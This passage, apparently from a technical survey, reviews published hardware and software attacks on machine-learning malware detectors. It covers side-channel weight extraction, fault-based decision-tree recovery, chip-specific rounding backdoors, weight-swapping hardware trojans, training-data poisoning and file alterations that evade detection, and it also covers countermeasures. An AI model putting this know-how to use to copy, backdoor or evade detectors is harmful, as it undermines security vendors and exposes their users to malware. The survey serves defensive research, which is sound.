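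| Input | Result if the weight is 3 | Result if the weight is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 = 1001 (two 1s) | 15 = 1111 (four 1s) |
| 5 | 15 = 1111 (four 1s) | 25 = 11001 (three 1s) |

If the emission is stronger for the input 5 than for the input 3, the weight is probably 3. A real attacker predicts the emissions for every possible weight and thousands or millions of inputs, then keeps the weight whose predictions correlate best with the traces. Because a layer adds up its products one at a time, the attacker can find the first weight, use it to calculate the running total, and then find the second. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, so each step is a small search.

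Some weights are hard to tell apart. Multiplying a number by 6 gives the same binary digits as multiplying it by 3, shifted one place, so both products always have the same number of 1s. Attackers get around this by predicting how many bits change when the chip adds the product to its running total.

### Architecture, weights, input and output

These attacks recover different information about a model, and some of it is more useful than the rest against a malware detector. Knowing the architecture helps an attacker choose a suitable surrogate, and CoarseHammer can ruin a network with bit flips using only that knowledge. An attacker who also recovers the weights has a full copy of the model.

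Recovering a model's input is serious for a medical device or a security camera. It matters less for malware detection because the malware author already has the program that the detector examines, although the recovered input could reveal which features the detector uses.

Recovering a model's output is useful to an attacker if a detector hides its verdicts, for example by sending them only to an administrator. Horváth and colleagues recorded the emission of a circuit board while it classified handwritten digits. A second network, trained on these traces, identified the digit 88.6% of the time without information about the first network's architecture. The same method might distinguish a detector's "malware" verdicts from its "harmless" ones, but none of the attacks in this section targeted a malware detector.

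### Weights from a graphics processor

In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues recovered neural-network weights from two Nvidia Jetson boards, which are small computers with graphics processors, used in cameras, drones and robots. They removed the heat sink, placed a magnetic probe close to the chip and recorded its electromagnetic emissions with a fast oscilloscope. They assumed the attacker knows the network's architecture and has a second, identical board for learning where each weight leaks.

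| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | 16-bit fractions | 8-bit whole numbers |
| Traces needed, at most | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to record them | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align them | 1–2 days | 1 day |
| Analysis per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Recovered | 9,564 parameters in two layers | 316 parameters in one layer |

The network, a version of the image classifier EfficientNet, has millions of parameters. Extracting a million of them at six minutes each would take one computer more than 11 years. But the work is easy to divide among computers, and Horvath and colleagues think a wealthy company or a state could extract them all. They filled the networks with random weights instead of training them.

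Their test on a dense layer, in which every neuron receives every input, is closer to an attack on a malware detector that works from a list of features. The Orin Nano multiplies four 8-bit weights in one step, so an attacker would have to guess all four together, out of about 4.3 billion combinations. The team avoided this by setting three of the four inputs to zero, and then needed about 300,000 traces on average. Someone attacking a malware detector would need programs whose features are zero in the right places. This may be possible with some file features, but no running program has zero branches and zero cache accesses.

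*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, March 2026) extended the method to Tensor Cores, the units that do most of the neural-network arithmetic on newer Nvidia chips. The researchers also picked up emission through glass, one metre from a desktop graphics card running a language model. They describe the long-distance work as exploratory, and their close-range attack again used a small two-layer network.

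### Settings and inputs from Google's Edge TPU

Google's Edge TPU is a neural processing unit for small devices, and Google has not published its internal design. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) recovered the settings of the networks running on one, including the type and size of each layer and the function it applies. They used a Coral development board, an electromagnetic probe on a motorised table, and an oscilloscope.

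A layer can have about 5,500 combinations of settings. For each one, the attacker loads a test network onto the same kind of board as the victim's, records a trace, and checks how closely it matches the victim's trace. A layer's trace also depends on the layers before it, so a two-layer network has about 30 million combinations. To avoid searching them all, the team identified the first layer, copied it into every test network, and then tested combinations for the second. This takes about three hours per layer, or three and a half days for a 28-layer network and a month for the largest network tested, which has 242 layers.

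Across 18 networks, the attack recovered 99.91% of the settings. One of its few errors was counting 963 neurons in a layer that had 965. The 99.91% figure depends on the attacker correctly guessing which earlier layers feed into a later one when a network has branches. The attack does not recover any weights, so the attacker would still have to train the copy.

In *Leaking at the Edge* (2026), Pankner, Gnad and colleagues used the same device's electromagnetic emissions to reconstruct the images it was processing. They combined the measurements with a generative neural network, which produces images and can fill in plausible detail, so a sharp reconstruction may not be exact.

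### A timing leak in Intel's matrix unit

The attacks on the Jetson boards and the Edge TPU need a probe next to the chip. The attack in *THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) needs only an ordinary user's program on the same machine. It targets AMX, a unit inside recent Intel server processors that multiplies matrices for neural networks. AMX works faster when the matrices contain zeros. A thousand multiplications took an average of 54,005 clock cycles with no zeros and 38,747 with all zeros.

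The attacker sends the network a random input containing some zeros, then the same input with the zero and non-zero positions swapped, and times both. A weight slows the calculation only when both it and its input are non-zero. Over many such pairs, the inputs to non-zero weights are therefore non-zero more often in the slower run. On a server with a Xeon Gold 5420+ processor, the attack identified which of 64 weights were zero with 100% accuracy after 50 minutes, but only 60% accuracy after five minutes.

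The network had a single layer, and the attack did not recover the values of the other weights. Still, an attacker who found a zero weight in a malware detector's first layer would learn that the corresponding feature does not affect that neuron. Laptops and phones don't have AMX, so for now this leak affects servers, including any that classify files for a security vendor.

*GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, describes another leak in AMX. AMX powers down in stages when idle, and waking it can take 20,000 cycles instead of 50. A program on the same processor core can time one operation to learn whether a network has used AMX recently. In one test, a network passed each input to either a large or a small sub-network. The attack always identified which one had run when the two differed by at least eight layers, but failed when they differed by only two.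 A malware detector that uses a small model first and a large one only for doubtful programs could leak in the same way. An attacker would then learn which programs had looked suspicious, even if the detector eventually cleared them.

### Recovering a decision tree with faults

Most of the detectors that Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues studied are decision trees, rule lists or combinations of them, which have no weights to multiply. *BarkBeetle* (Wang, Sander and colleagues, 2025) attacks decision trees, using voltage faults to reveal the model rather than damage it.

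Suppose a decision tree contains the comparison "is x less than T?", where T is a secret whole number from 1 to 16. An attacker who can see the answer can find T in four queries, because each query halves the range. Say T is 11. With x = 8 the answer is yes, so T is between 9 and 16. With x = 12 it is no, so T is between 9 and 12. With x = 10 it is yes, so T is 11 or 12. With x = 11 it is no, so T is 11. A 32-bit integer has 2³² possible values, so finding it takes at most 32 queries.

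This works only if the tree's final answer depends on that one comparison. Suppose a path to one leaf (an end point of the tree) checks whether x is less than 9, then less than 6, then less than 3. An attacker who varies x finds only the 3, because any larger value leads to a different leaf. BarkBeetle briefly disturbs the supply voltage during the last comparison so that the tree continues as if the answer were yes. The leaf then changes at 6, and the attacker finds that threshold by repeatedly halving the search range. Forcing a yes on the last two comparisons reveals the 9. The attacker must know when each comparison runs, which Wang and colleagues assume a side channel can reveal.

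The team tested the faults on a board with an RP2350, a Raspberry Pi microcontroller. The chip ran a decision tree for diagnosing diabetes, which had a depth of 5 and 11 leaves. An ideal attack on this tree takes 248 queries, 29 of them with a fault. In practice, many glitches failed. The paper's introduction says repeated attempts added roughly 1,900 queries, but its results section reports 703 extra runs. The researchers had turned off the chip's built-in glitch detection.

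An older method without faults needs 256 queries for the same tree, so even 703 extra runs make BarkBeetle much slower. For a tree with 147 leaves, BarkBeetle ideally needs 4,092 queries, compared with 11,460 for the older method. But 831 of those 4,092 queries involve faults, which would take about 20,000 extra runs at the rate of the smaller test. More reliable equipment, such as a laser, could make BarkBeetle the faster method. The older method misses repeated comparisons like the 6 and the 9, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that both methods produce equally accurate copies, and accuracy is all a malware author needs.

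The way malware detectors get their input also protects them. Halving the range requires exact control of x, but the attacker can only write a program that causes roughly the right number of cache misses. In the evasion experiment by Pudukotai Dinakarrao and colleagues, the counts were off by about 2% on average. If the uncertainty is 2% of the whole range, halving stops helping after about six steps. The attacker then has only an approximate threshold, which may still be good enough for evasion with some margin.

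BarkBeetle also requires telling the leaves apart, which is harder when a detector has only two answers. The number of comparisons on each path can help, unless two paths have the same answer and the same length. The attack does not work directly on boosted ensembles, which output only the sum of many trees' results.

### What remains infeasible

No one has yet used a physical side channel to recover all the weights of a large, trained network from a real device. One reason, which Horváth and colleagues described in 2024, is that the attacker uses the recovered weights of one layer to calculate the inputs of the next, so errors build up. In their simulations, the image network MobileNet stayed above 77.8% accuracy only when the correlation between the recovered and real weights was above 0.9994, and they judged that existing attacks were not precise enough.

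*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether side channels reveal a model under conditions that heavily favour the attacker, using simulated traces without noise and trained networks. Under such conditions, an attacker can recover a standard encryption key with fewer than ten traces. Making an approximate copy of an eight-layer image network took 5,000 traces, and copying an 11-layer network took 20,000. For a 21-layer network, 200,000 traces were not enough. The number of traces needed grew exponentially with depth and depended little on the number of weights. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million traces.

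Training makes a network discard detail, which makes the weights in later layers harder to recover. Inputs that look very different to the first layer produce increasingly similar values in later ones, and the attacker needs varied values to tell one candidate weight from another. Rounding causes another problem. In the 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers just above 8 are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.001 or 0.002 to a running total of 8 leaves it at 8, and the attacker cannot tell from the trace which one the chip added. The same rounding often makes the difference unimportant to the network's answer, which helps explain why an approximate copy takes far fewer traces than an exact one.

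Rakin, who helped develop progressive bit search, reached a similar view in *Spilling the Neural Tea*, an April 2026 article on the blog Computer Architecture Today. He wrote that side channels have often revealed architectures but that none can reliably recover the weights of very large models. He recommended collecting coarser information, such as the signs of the weights or which ones are zero, and using it to help train a copy.

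These limits protect a small malware detector much less than a large image network. A linear model with four counters has four weights and a constant, and no deeper layers in which errors could build up. But the attacker has to know the inputs precisely to predict the emission, and performance counts vary from run to run. A detector in a protected area could therefore be hard to copy simply because nobody outside that area knows exactly what it measured.

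### When a side channel is worth the effort

Attackers don't need a side channel to extract the model from much endpoint software. If a security product installs its model as a file, an attacker can buy the product and study the file, or observe the model in memory on a computer they control. Encrypting the file only delays this, because the device has to decrypt the model to run it. *BarraCUDA*, by contrast, assumes that no software weakness gives access to the weights.

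Side channels matter most when a detector is built into a chip, like the circuits in *Silent Blindness*, or runs in an enclave, a protected area of the processor such as Intel's SGX. Physical access is a smaller obstacle here than in fault attacks on a victim's device, because the attacker can buy an identical device, open it and measure it for weeks. If every device contains the same detector, a copy made from one device can be used against all of them until the vendor changes the model.

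Khasawneh and colleagues copied a simple detector almost perfectly just by querying it. An attacker therefore has little reason to record millions of side-channel traces unless they can't see the detector's verdicts or can test only a limited number of programs.

### Masking, constant-time code and enclaves

Masking makes the numbers inside the chip random without changing the result. To hide the weight 5, the chip could pick a random number before each run, say 37, and store the weight as 37 and −32. It multiplies the input x by each and later adds the products, which gives 37x − 32x = 5x. If the random number can take any value in the chip's range, neither product on its own reveals the weight. An attacker can still combine measurements of both, but this takes many more traces. Functions such as ReLU are harder to mask, because the chip has to determine whether the total is negative without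 putting the two parts together. Horváth and colleagues report that existing designs are effective but take extra time and chip area. The chip can also shuffle the order of the multiplications, so that the attacker doesn't know which weight a part of the trace belongs to.

Constant-time code performs the same steps whatever the data. A decision tree written this way would make every comparison for every program and then pick the right leaf, which hides the path length that BarkBeetle relies on. For a tree with a hundred or so comparisons, this should take very little extra computation. But constant-time code does not hide power use, and it fails if the hardware itself takes longer over some numbers than others, as AMX does. Making a network take equally long for every input also failed to stop the attack by Kalyanapu and colleagues, who measured the state of AMX rather than the network's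 running time. Keeping AMX powered up all the time would hide most of the difference, but it used 2.6% to 12.3% more power in tests by Dizani and colleagues. A firmware update that Lenovo released in June 2024 blocks the most serious forms of the later attack, but the earlier leak remained.

An enclave stops malware with administrator rights from reading the model out of memory, which constant-time code and masking cannot do. But the chip can still emit a signal or take longer over some calculations, and both AMX leaks also affect code in Intel's SGX enclaves. A vendor who puts a detector in an enclave to keep it secret therefore still needs masking or constant-time code inside the enclave. The Hacker News' *side-channel attack* page also describes TEE.Fail, a physical attack from October 2025 that extracted secrets from Intel and AMD enclaves on machines with DDR5 memory.

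## Differences between chips and tampered chips

Small rounding differences between chips are usually harmless, but an attacker who can alter a detector's model before the vendor ships it can use them to create a backdoor. A tampered chip can calculate with different weights from those in memory, so checking the stored model won't reveal the change.

### Why two chips get different sums

The usual 32-bit format for fractions holds about seven decimal digits. Near 100 million, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so a chip that adds 1 to 100,000,000 has to round the result back to 100,000,000. The order of the steps therefore matters:

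(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

A neuron may add up thousands of products. Graphics processors split such sums into blocks, add the blocks in parallel and combine the results. The best block size depends on the chip. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of summing the squares of 10,000 numbers that all equal 0.01. The exact answer is 1, but an Nvidia A100 returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905.

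Chips can also differ in the precision of their running totals. *Do You Feel Dizzy?* (2026) describes a program that runs language models and adds 16-bit products in 16 bits on ARM processors but in 32 bits on Intel-compatible ones. Some chips replace a calculation with a lookup in a built-in table. The phone NPU in *I-Parakeet* (2026), a study of speech recognition, does this for one function, so its results differ from those of the researchers' simulator.

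Even a single graphics card may not produce exactly the same result each time it runs the same calculation, because its parallel threads can finish in a different order. *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025) reports that another program multiplying matrices on the same card can disturb this order enough to change a classifier's answer for an unaltered input. The classifier was already nearly undecided about the affected inputs, and the most effective matrix size varied erratically from one input to the next.

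### When the verdict changes

The toy detector in the first section flagged programs that scored above 0.7. An error in the seventh decimal place could change the verdict on a program scoring 0.69999998, but not on one scoring 0.83. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, two chips whose scores differed by one millionth would disagree on about one program in a million. They are even less likely to disagree when the detector is a single decision tree, because two chips that compare the same features with the same cut-offs will follow the same path.

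Networks with 8-bit weights are more sensitive to the choice of chip. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran the same image classifier on several chips and counted how many of 1,000 images received the same answer on both chips of a pair. These are four of the pairs:

| Pair | Integer routine | Same answer, 32-bit | Same answer, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ARM processors (Jetson, Raspberry Pi 5) | Same | 1,000 | 1,000 |
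| Raspberry Pi 5 and Intel desktop processor | Different | 1,000 | 958 |
| Jetson's ARM processor and its graphics processor | Different | 1,000 | 961 |
| ARM processor and DEEPX NPU | Different | Not measured | 939 |

Adding whole numbers is exact in any order, so the difference between chips arises afterwards, when each chip scales its totals back to 8 bits and rounds them. Two processors that used the same routine gave matching results on every image, even though they were on different boards. The NPU's result is not strictly comparable, because its compiler had to convert the weights to 8 bits itself.

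Accuracy barely changed because the disagreements turned about as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong. A vendor who looks only at average accuracy would miss these disagreements. *Taming the Security-Energy Paradox* (2026) found that neural networks for detecting Android malware lost almost no accuracy when reduced from 32 to 8 bits, but that does not show that they still flagged the same apps.

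Shin's 4% is probably too high for a malware detector, because a detector has only one threshold, while an image classifier with 1,000 possible answers has many near-ties. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (Basciano, Farina and Monteleone, 2026) provides the closest measurement on malware. Its models take a description of a Windows program and answer questions such as whether it injects code into another process. Reusing stored calculations and switching to another graphics card together changed 0.35% of 13,500 answers, or about 47, so the card alone accounts for at most 0.35%. These answers were about single behaviours, not verdicts on files.

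Some differences between chips are bugs. In *Mind the Gap*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025) assembled random models from pieces of real ones and compared the outputs of 87,840 of them on other chips with their outputs on an Nvidia chip. The outputs differed by more than a small tolerance for 0.2% of the models on an AMD chip, 0.4% on Intel, 5.1% on Huawei and 14.1% on a Mac. Because the models were random, these rates are little guide to how often a working detector's verdict would change, but some of the faults could affect one. For example, a common operation on the Mac sometimes turned invalid values into zeros, which could make a failed calculation look like a normal score.

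### One detector on a mixed fleet

If a vendor tests a detector on an ordinary processor, but the product uses a graphics processor or NPU on machines that have one, the measured recall and false-positive rate may not hold on every machine. This is an inference from these results, since Shin and Wen and colleagues did not test malware detectors.

Even a few changed verdicts can matter when the vendor wants a very low false-positive rate. Basciano and colleagues set one threshold so that 27 of 2,785 harmless files scored above it, a rate of 0.97%. If another chip scored ten more harmless files above the threshold, the rate would rise to 1.33%.

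A failed conversion would do far more damage. When Shin submitted an 8-bit model to Qualcomm's tools for its phone and car NPUs, the NPU did not apply the model's scaling factors. Accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%, yet the model compiled and ran without an error message. Letting Qualcomm's tools do the conversion restored accuracy to 73.5%. DEEPX's compiler rejected the same kind of model, which is safer. A malware detector that failed in Qualcomm's way might flag nothing on one type of phone while working normally on the rest.

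### Backdoors that only some chips activate

Möller and colleagues used rounding differences between chips to build a backdoor that needs no trigger in the input. The attacker picks one input and changes the model so that one chip classifies it correctly and another does not. The attacker must know which chips the victim uses and be able to alter the model before deployment, for example by supplying it or tampering with it in transit.

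The attack alternates between two steps. In the first, the attacker trains the model on one chip until the chosen input's two highest class scores are almost tied, while keeping the weights close to their original values. This moves the decision boundary next to the input. Ordinary training can't make the two chips classify the input differently, because rounding errors have no useful gradient, so in the second step the attacker makes 256 variants of the model and tries them on both chips. Half of the variants add the same numbers in a different order, and the other half have five flipped bits in their weights. The attack stops when the two chips classify the chosen input differently.

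The team tested three image classifiers on five Nvidia platforms, including data-centre cards and a workstation card, using 32-bit numbers and two 16-bit formats. They made 100 attempts for each pair of platforms. With 32-bit numbers, the average success rate for each platform was between 94% and 100%, except in one case where two platforms computed identical results, leaving no difference to exploit. The altered models typically kept 99.8% of their original accuracy. For one of the classifiers, the first step alone succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 96% for the full attack.

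The attacker can also make a single platform produce a wrong output while all the others produce the correct one, which worked in 64% to 99% of attempts. Hiding several chosen inputs in one model is harder. The success rate stayed above 50% for up to four inputs and then fell further.

The team also tried four defences on finished backdoors:

| Defence | Backdoors that still worked |
|---|---|
| Adding small random noise to the input | Most, until the noise exceeded about 1,000 rounding steps |
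| Processing several inputs together | Between almost none and almost all, depending on the model and chips |
| Running a 32-bit model partly in 16 bits | About 10% to 25% |
| One further step of training on clean data | 0% to 6% |

Möller and colleagues recommend further training, which a security vendor could easily do before shipping a model obtained from someone else.

A malware author who can alter a detector before deployment could plant an ordinary backdoor that works on every chip and for any malware carrying the trigger. A hardware-triggered backdoor covers only a few chosen files, but it is harder to investigate because an analyst who reran a missed file on a laboratory machine with a different chip would see the detector flag it correctly.

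An attack that exploits rounding differences between chips would probably work only on detectors that use file features, which are identical on every machine. A thousand rounding steps in 32-bit arithmetic change a value by about 0.01%. Malware can control its performance counts only to within about 2%, so in a detector that uses those counts, this variation would usually hide the rounding differences.

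An attacker can also make a model give different answers on different chips without altering the model. Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, adjusted images until the same network gave different answers with different mathematics libraries. When one library ran on a graphics card and the other on an ordinary processor, the attack succeeded for 95% to 100% of images on two of three tasks. When both libraries ran on ordinary processors, it succeeded for 9% to 44% on those tasks. On the third task, which used a simpler network, it succeeded for 16% to 24% with every pair of libraries. The attack requires full access to the model and the libraries. An attacker with that access who can alter malware until its score is near the detection threshold can often alter it slightly more and evade the detector on every chip, so exploiting differences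 between chips adds little.

### A circuit that swaps the weights

A hardware trojan is a malicious circuit that someone adds to a chip during design or manufacture. In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) built one into a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx. They ran the modified design on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the owner can reconfigure after manufacture, so they could test the trojan without having a chip made.

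The maker of an accelerator usually doesn't know which models the chip will run, so the trojan has to be programmable. It stays dormant until the attacker gains access to a particular device, extracts its model and works out which weights to replace. The attacker then loads the replacements into the trojan.

The researchers put the trojan in the part of the accelerator that copies weights from main memory to the chip's own memory. When the memory address in a request for weights matches one on the trojan's list, the trojan substitutes its own weights, and the accelerator calculates with those. Hashing the weights in main memory before every verdict would reveal a Rowhammer flip but not this substitution, because the model in main memory never changes.

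An accelerator has little spare memory, so the team looked for a backdoor that changes as few weights as possible. It trained only the last layer of a traffic-sign classifier, penalised every change and then discarded the changes that mattered least. Before the team reduced the weights to 8 bits, seven changes made the attack work 90% of the time. On the actual device, 30 changes made the classifier read a stop sign as "right of way" 78% of the time when the image contained a trigger covering about 6% of its area. More changes raised that rate only to about 83%. Accuracy on normal images stayed at about 94%, the same as for the unaltered 8-bit model.

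The trojan made the circuit 0.24% larger and did not slow it down. The team loaded the replacement weights by reconfiguring the FPGA. An ordinary chip cannot be reconfigured this way, so the attacker would also have to build in a hidden way to program the trojan. The attacker needs access to the supply chain and, later, to the victim's device, which Warnecke and colleagues consider realistic for states and multinational corporations. The later *HAMLOCK* assumes similar access to the supply chain.

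No published trojan appears to target performance counters or a malware detector. A trojan could conceivably make a counter report too few cache misses under a secret condition, which would mislead every detector that reads the counter, however well the vendor protected the model. A trojan inside a detector might need to change very little, since one simulated fault hid most malware from the J48 decision tree of Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues.

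### Testing, rounding and inspection

A vendor can catch ordinary differences by running the same files on every type of chip it supports and comparing the individual verdicts. If a chip changes 0.35% of verdicts, a test with about 850 randomly chosen files has a 95% chance of finding at least one change. A failed conversion like Qualcomm's would show up almost immediately. But random files would almost never reveal a hardware-triggered backdoor, because it affects only the few inputs the attacker picked.

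Counter-based detectors need a stricter test because their inputs also depend on the chip. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), which classifies the work that graphics cards are doing, offers a suitable method. Its classifier was trained on eight types of card and tested on a ninth, with each type left out in turn. Classifiers trained on only one type of card worked less well on other types.

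Rounding the score before comparing it with the threshold does not solve the problem. If a detector rounds to two decimal places and flags scores of 0.70 or higher, 0.694999 and 0.695001 still get different verdicts, because rounding only moves the boundary from 0.70 to 0.695. Shin tried a related fix inside the network, restricting the scaling factors to powers of two so that every chip could apply them the same way. Agreement between the Raspberry Pi and the Intel processor fell from 958 images to 919 or 869, depending on how he rounded the factors. Using the same integer routine on every device would work better, but the vendor would lose much of the speed of a graphics processor or NPU.

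It is more practical to treat scores near the threshold as undecided and send those programs to a second check. Basciano and colleagues' detector already marks a band of doubtful scores. If the band is wider than any difference in score between chips, a change of chip can move a program into or out of the band, but not across it. This should also work against hardware-triggered backdoors, which depend on keeping the chosen input very close to the threshold. The drawback is that more programs need a second check.

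Möller, Pirch and colleagues propose adding noise that depends on the input and a secret key. The same file always gets the same noise, so verdicts stay repeatable, but an attacker without the key can't precisely target the differences between two chips. The defence cut their attack's success rate to below 1% on the two tasks where they tested it.

Finding a trojan is much harder. Warnecke and colleagues suggest comparing many of the accelerator's outputs with those of the same 8-bit model running in software. Comparing exact scores would be more sensitive than comparing verdicts, because the replaced weights can alter scores even without the trigger. But comparing scores requires software that reproduces the accelerator's rounding exactly. Otherwise, the tester can't tell the effect of a few replaced weights from the ordinary differences that Shin measured. A second accelerator of the same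 type could serve as the reference instead, if nobody has programmed its trojan.

The vendor could also shuffle the order in which it sends weights to the accelerator, so that the trojan replaces the wrong ones or none. This may stop the attack without revealing the trojan. To find the circuit, an investigator has to photograph the chip layer by layer with an electron microscope, reconstruct its wiring and recognise the malicious part, usually without a clean design for comparison. Warnecke and colleagues consider this infeasible in practice, and even a state could not do it for large numbers of chips.

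Building a checking circuit into the chip may be a cheaper way to detect trojans. *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Microprocessors via Hardware Error Correction Code-based Modules* (2025) describes one for a small open-design processor on an FPGA. The circuit detected every trojan activation in the tests without a false alarm and added less than 1% to the main logic. The tests did not cover a trojan that replaces a neural network's weights. The checker also has to come from someone other than the attacker, because a chip designer who added a trojan could leave out the checker or disable it.

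## What hardware attacks add for an attacker on an endpoint

A malware author can get past a detector by changing the malware's file or by feeding misleading examples to the vendor. An attacker with enough control of the device can also overwrite the detector's model in memory. None of these methods requires a hardware fault, a probe or a tampered chip, so a hardware attack is worth the effort only where they fail or are harder to carry out.

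### Changing the file

Changing the malware file is usually the easiest method because the attacker can do most of the work without touching the victim's machine. *PhantomCall* (2026) describes an attack of this kind for Windows programs. The attack adds functions that run but do nothing useful, which alters the map of which functions call which. The attacker sees the detector's score after each change and uses it to choose the next one.

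The best version evaded three research classifiers in 85% to 100% of cases, at false-positive rates of 0.1% and 1%. In sandbox tests, 86% to 97% of the evasive files kept their malicious behaviour. Retraining the classifiers on altered files cut the attack's success rate to between 26% and 83%. Simple rules for detecting the added functions caught every altered file but also flagged 9.5% to 17.4% of harmless files, far too many for a product.

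Leading commercial products seem harder to fool. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, altered tens of thousands of real malware files with five existing tools. They measured evasion mainly against EMBER, a research classifier from 2018. Of the files that EMBER originally detected, 98.35% in one collection and 92.20% in another got past it after the changes. But most of the ten leading antivirus products they checked resisted the altered files, and the tools had little success against EMBER's 2024 successor.

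These results are only a rough guide to real products. Košťál and Jureček used VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus engines, and vendors may configure those engines differently from the products they sell. The team also didn't check whether the altered malware still worked. Dark Reading's *Researchers Bypass Next-Generation Endpoint Protection* describes an older attack on actual products. Two researchers at Deep Instinct, a competing vendor, got known malware past several unnamed products by changing details such as checksums and time stamps.

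### Overwriting the model with software

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a running model without a hardware attack. In *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Costales, Mao and colleagues (2020) planted one by using ordinary software to replace some of a network's weights in memory. The software needed administrator rights on Windows or the equivalent on Linux, and the attacker had to know the network's structure and weights.

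One of the four models was a malware detector that classified PDF files from 135 features, such as the length of the title and the number of scripts. The trigger was a particular combination of two harmless features. The table gives one of the smaller successful changes for each model. "Triggered inputs" shows how often the model gave the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger was present.

| Model | Parameters | Weights changed | Triggered inputs, before → after | Normal accuracy, before → after |
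|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious PDF files | 107,400 | 100 | 54.07% → 95.52% | 96.54% → 95.57% |
| Handwritten digits | 3.3 million | 200 | 8.93% → 98.85% | 99.24% → 98.39% |
| Ten kinds of object | 45.9 million | 1,000 | 9.89% → 92.79% | 95.01% → 92.15% |
| Steering a car | 2.1 million | 100 | 33.16% → 99.73% | 98.05% → 98.62% |

The PDF detector's starting point was 54% because half of the test files were harmless and should have passed anyway. The figures imply that the share of triggered malware that passed rose from about 8% to at least 91%. The paper's text describes the 54% as files classified as malicious, which doesn't fit how the team relabelled them. The 100 changed weights were adjacent, so the attacker needed only one overwrite. With ten adjacent weights, the score on triggered files was still 93%.

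Changing the weights with software is a much easier way to plant a backdoor than Rowhammer, because software can write any value to any weight. Hashing the weights before every verdict would reveal the change, but an attacker with administrator rights might be able to alter the hashing routine too.

### Poisoning the next update

Vendors retrain their models regularly, partly on files that outsiders supply. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) identify crowdsourced threat feeds as a natural place for an attacker to submit crafted files. Using 800,000 Windows programs, they showed that an attacker could plant a backdoor in both a neural network and a set of decision trees without controlling how the vendor labels the files.

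In *Lookin' Out My Backdoor! Investigating Backdooring Attacks Against DL-driven Malware Detectors* (2023), D'Onghia, Di Cesare and colleagues attacked the update process of MalConv, a neural network that detects malware from a program's raw bytes. Their attacker submits harmless programs that contain a trigger. The vendor correctly labels them harmless, and the network learns to treat the trigger as a sign of harmlessness. When the trigger was a fixed sequence of bytes, at most 8.5% of the malware carrying it passed as harmless. The team therefore used a pattern in the network's internal features, which many different byte sequences can produce.

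An attacker who knew the model completely could get all 4,000 triggered malware files past it by poisoning 0.1% of the update data. Without the weights, at most 38% of the files passed, and the attacker had to know a fifth of the original training data and poison 3% of the update data. An attacker who knew the architecture but neither the weights nor the training data reached 32% by poisoning 9%. Few outsiders could supply that much of a large vendor's data. Extracting the model first, from its file or through a side channel, would make the poisoning far more effective. Neither of the two existing detection methods tested could reliably find the backdoor.

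Wrong labels make poisoning easier. Košťál and Jureček trained a classifier on data in which 0.5% of the files were altered malware labelled as harmless. The share of altered malware that evaded detection rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. The classifier's F1 score on ordinary files stayed at about 99.6%, so a vendor who tested only on those files would not notice the attack. The effect may be smaller on more varied data, because this collection covered only 17 malware families. With correct labels, the same kind of files made the classifier harder to evade.

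### Access, equipment and reliability

The table below compares these methods with the hardware attacks from earlier sections. Its reliability figures measure different things, so they show how far each method has progressed but don't show which works best.

| Method | Access needed | Equipment | Reliability | What the attacker gains | Shown on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the file | None beforehand | None | 85–100% against three research classifiers, less against most leading products | One program passes | Malware detectors |
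| Poisoning an update | A way to supply training files | None | 32–100%, depending on knowledge of the model | A backdoor on every updated device | Malware detectors |
| Overwriting weights with software | Administrator | None | At least 91% of triggered malicious PDFs pass | A backdoor on one device | A PDF-malware detector |
| Shaping the hardware trace | Ordinary program | None | Recall fell from 83% to 18% in one test | One program passes a counter-based detector | Malware detectors built by researchers |
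| Rowhammer | Ordinary program, at best | None | Some bit flips on 11% of computers in a large test | A damaged or backdoored model, or administrator rights | Image, speech and language models |
| Voltage or clock faults from software | Administrator or kernel | None | Many computers now lock the voltage setting | Wrong results in a protected area | Other protected software |
| Voltage, electromagnetic or laser faults | Physical possession | Pulse generator or laser | The fault usually has to hit the right instant | Usually one wrong answer | Image classifiers |
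| Single faults in a detector's circuits | Depends on the cause | Depends on the cause | 3.9% of possible faults in one decision tree were critical | Missed malware | Malware detectors, in simulation only |
| Physical side channels | An identical device | Probe and oscilloscope | Days of recording for part of a network | A full or partial copy of the model | Mostly image classifiers |
| Timing side channels | Ordinary program | None | Found which of 64 weights were zero in 50 minutes | Partial knowledge of the model | A one-layer network on a server |
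| Rounding differences between chips | Control of the model before it ships | The victim's types of chip | Usually 94–100% for one chosen input | A few chosen files pass on some chips | Image classifiers |
| Chip trojan | Chip design or factory, then the device | Chip-design tools | 78% of triggered images | A backdoor that leaves the stored model intact | An image classifier on a reconfigurable chip |

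Rowhammer looks like the most attractive hardware attack in this table, because in the best case it needs no special rights or equipment. But until recently, nobody had tested it on many ordinary computers. For *FLIPPYRAM*, Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues (2026) handed out thousands of USB sticks with a fully automatic test and collected results from 822 computers. The test ran up to seven existing Rowhammer tools and flipped bits on 93 of the computers (11.3%).

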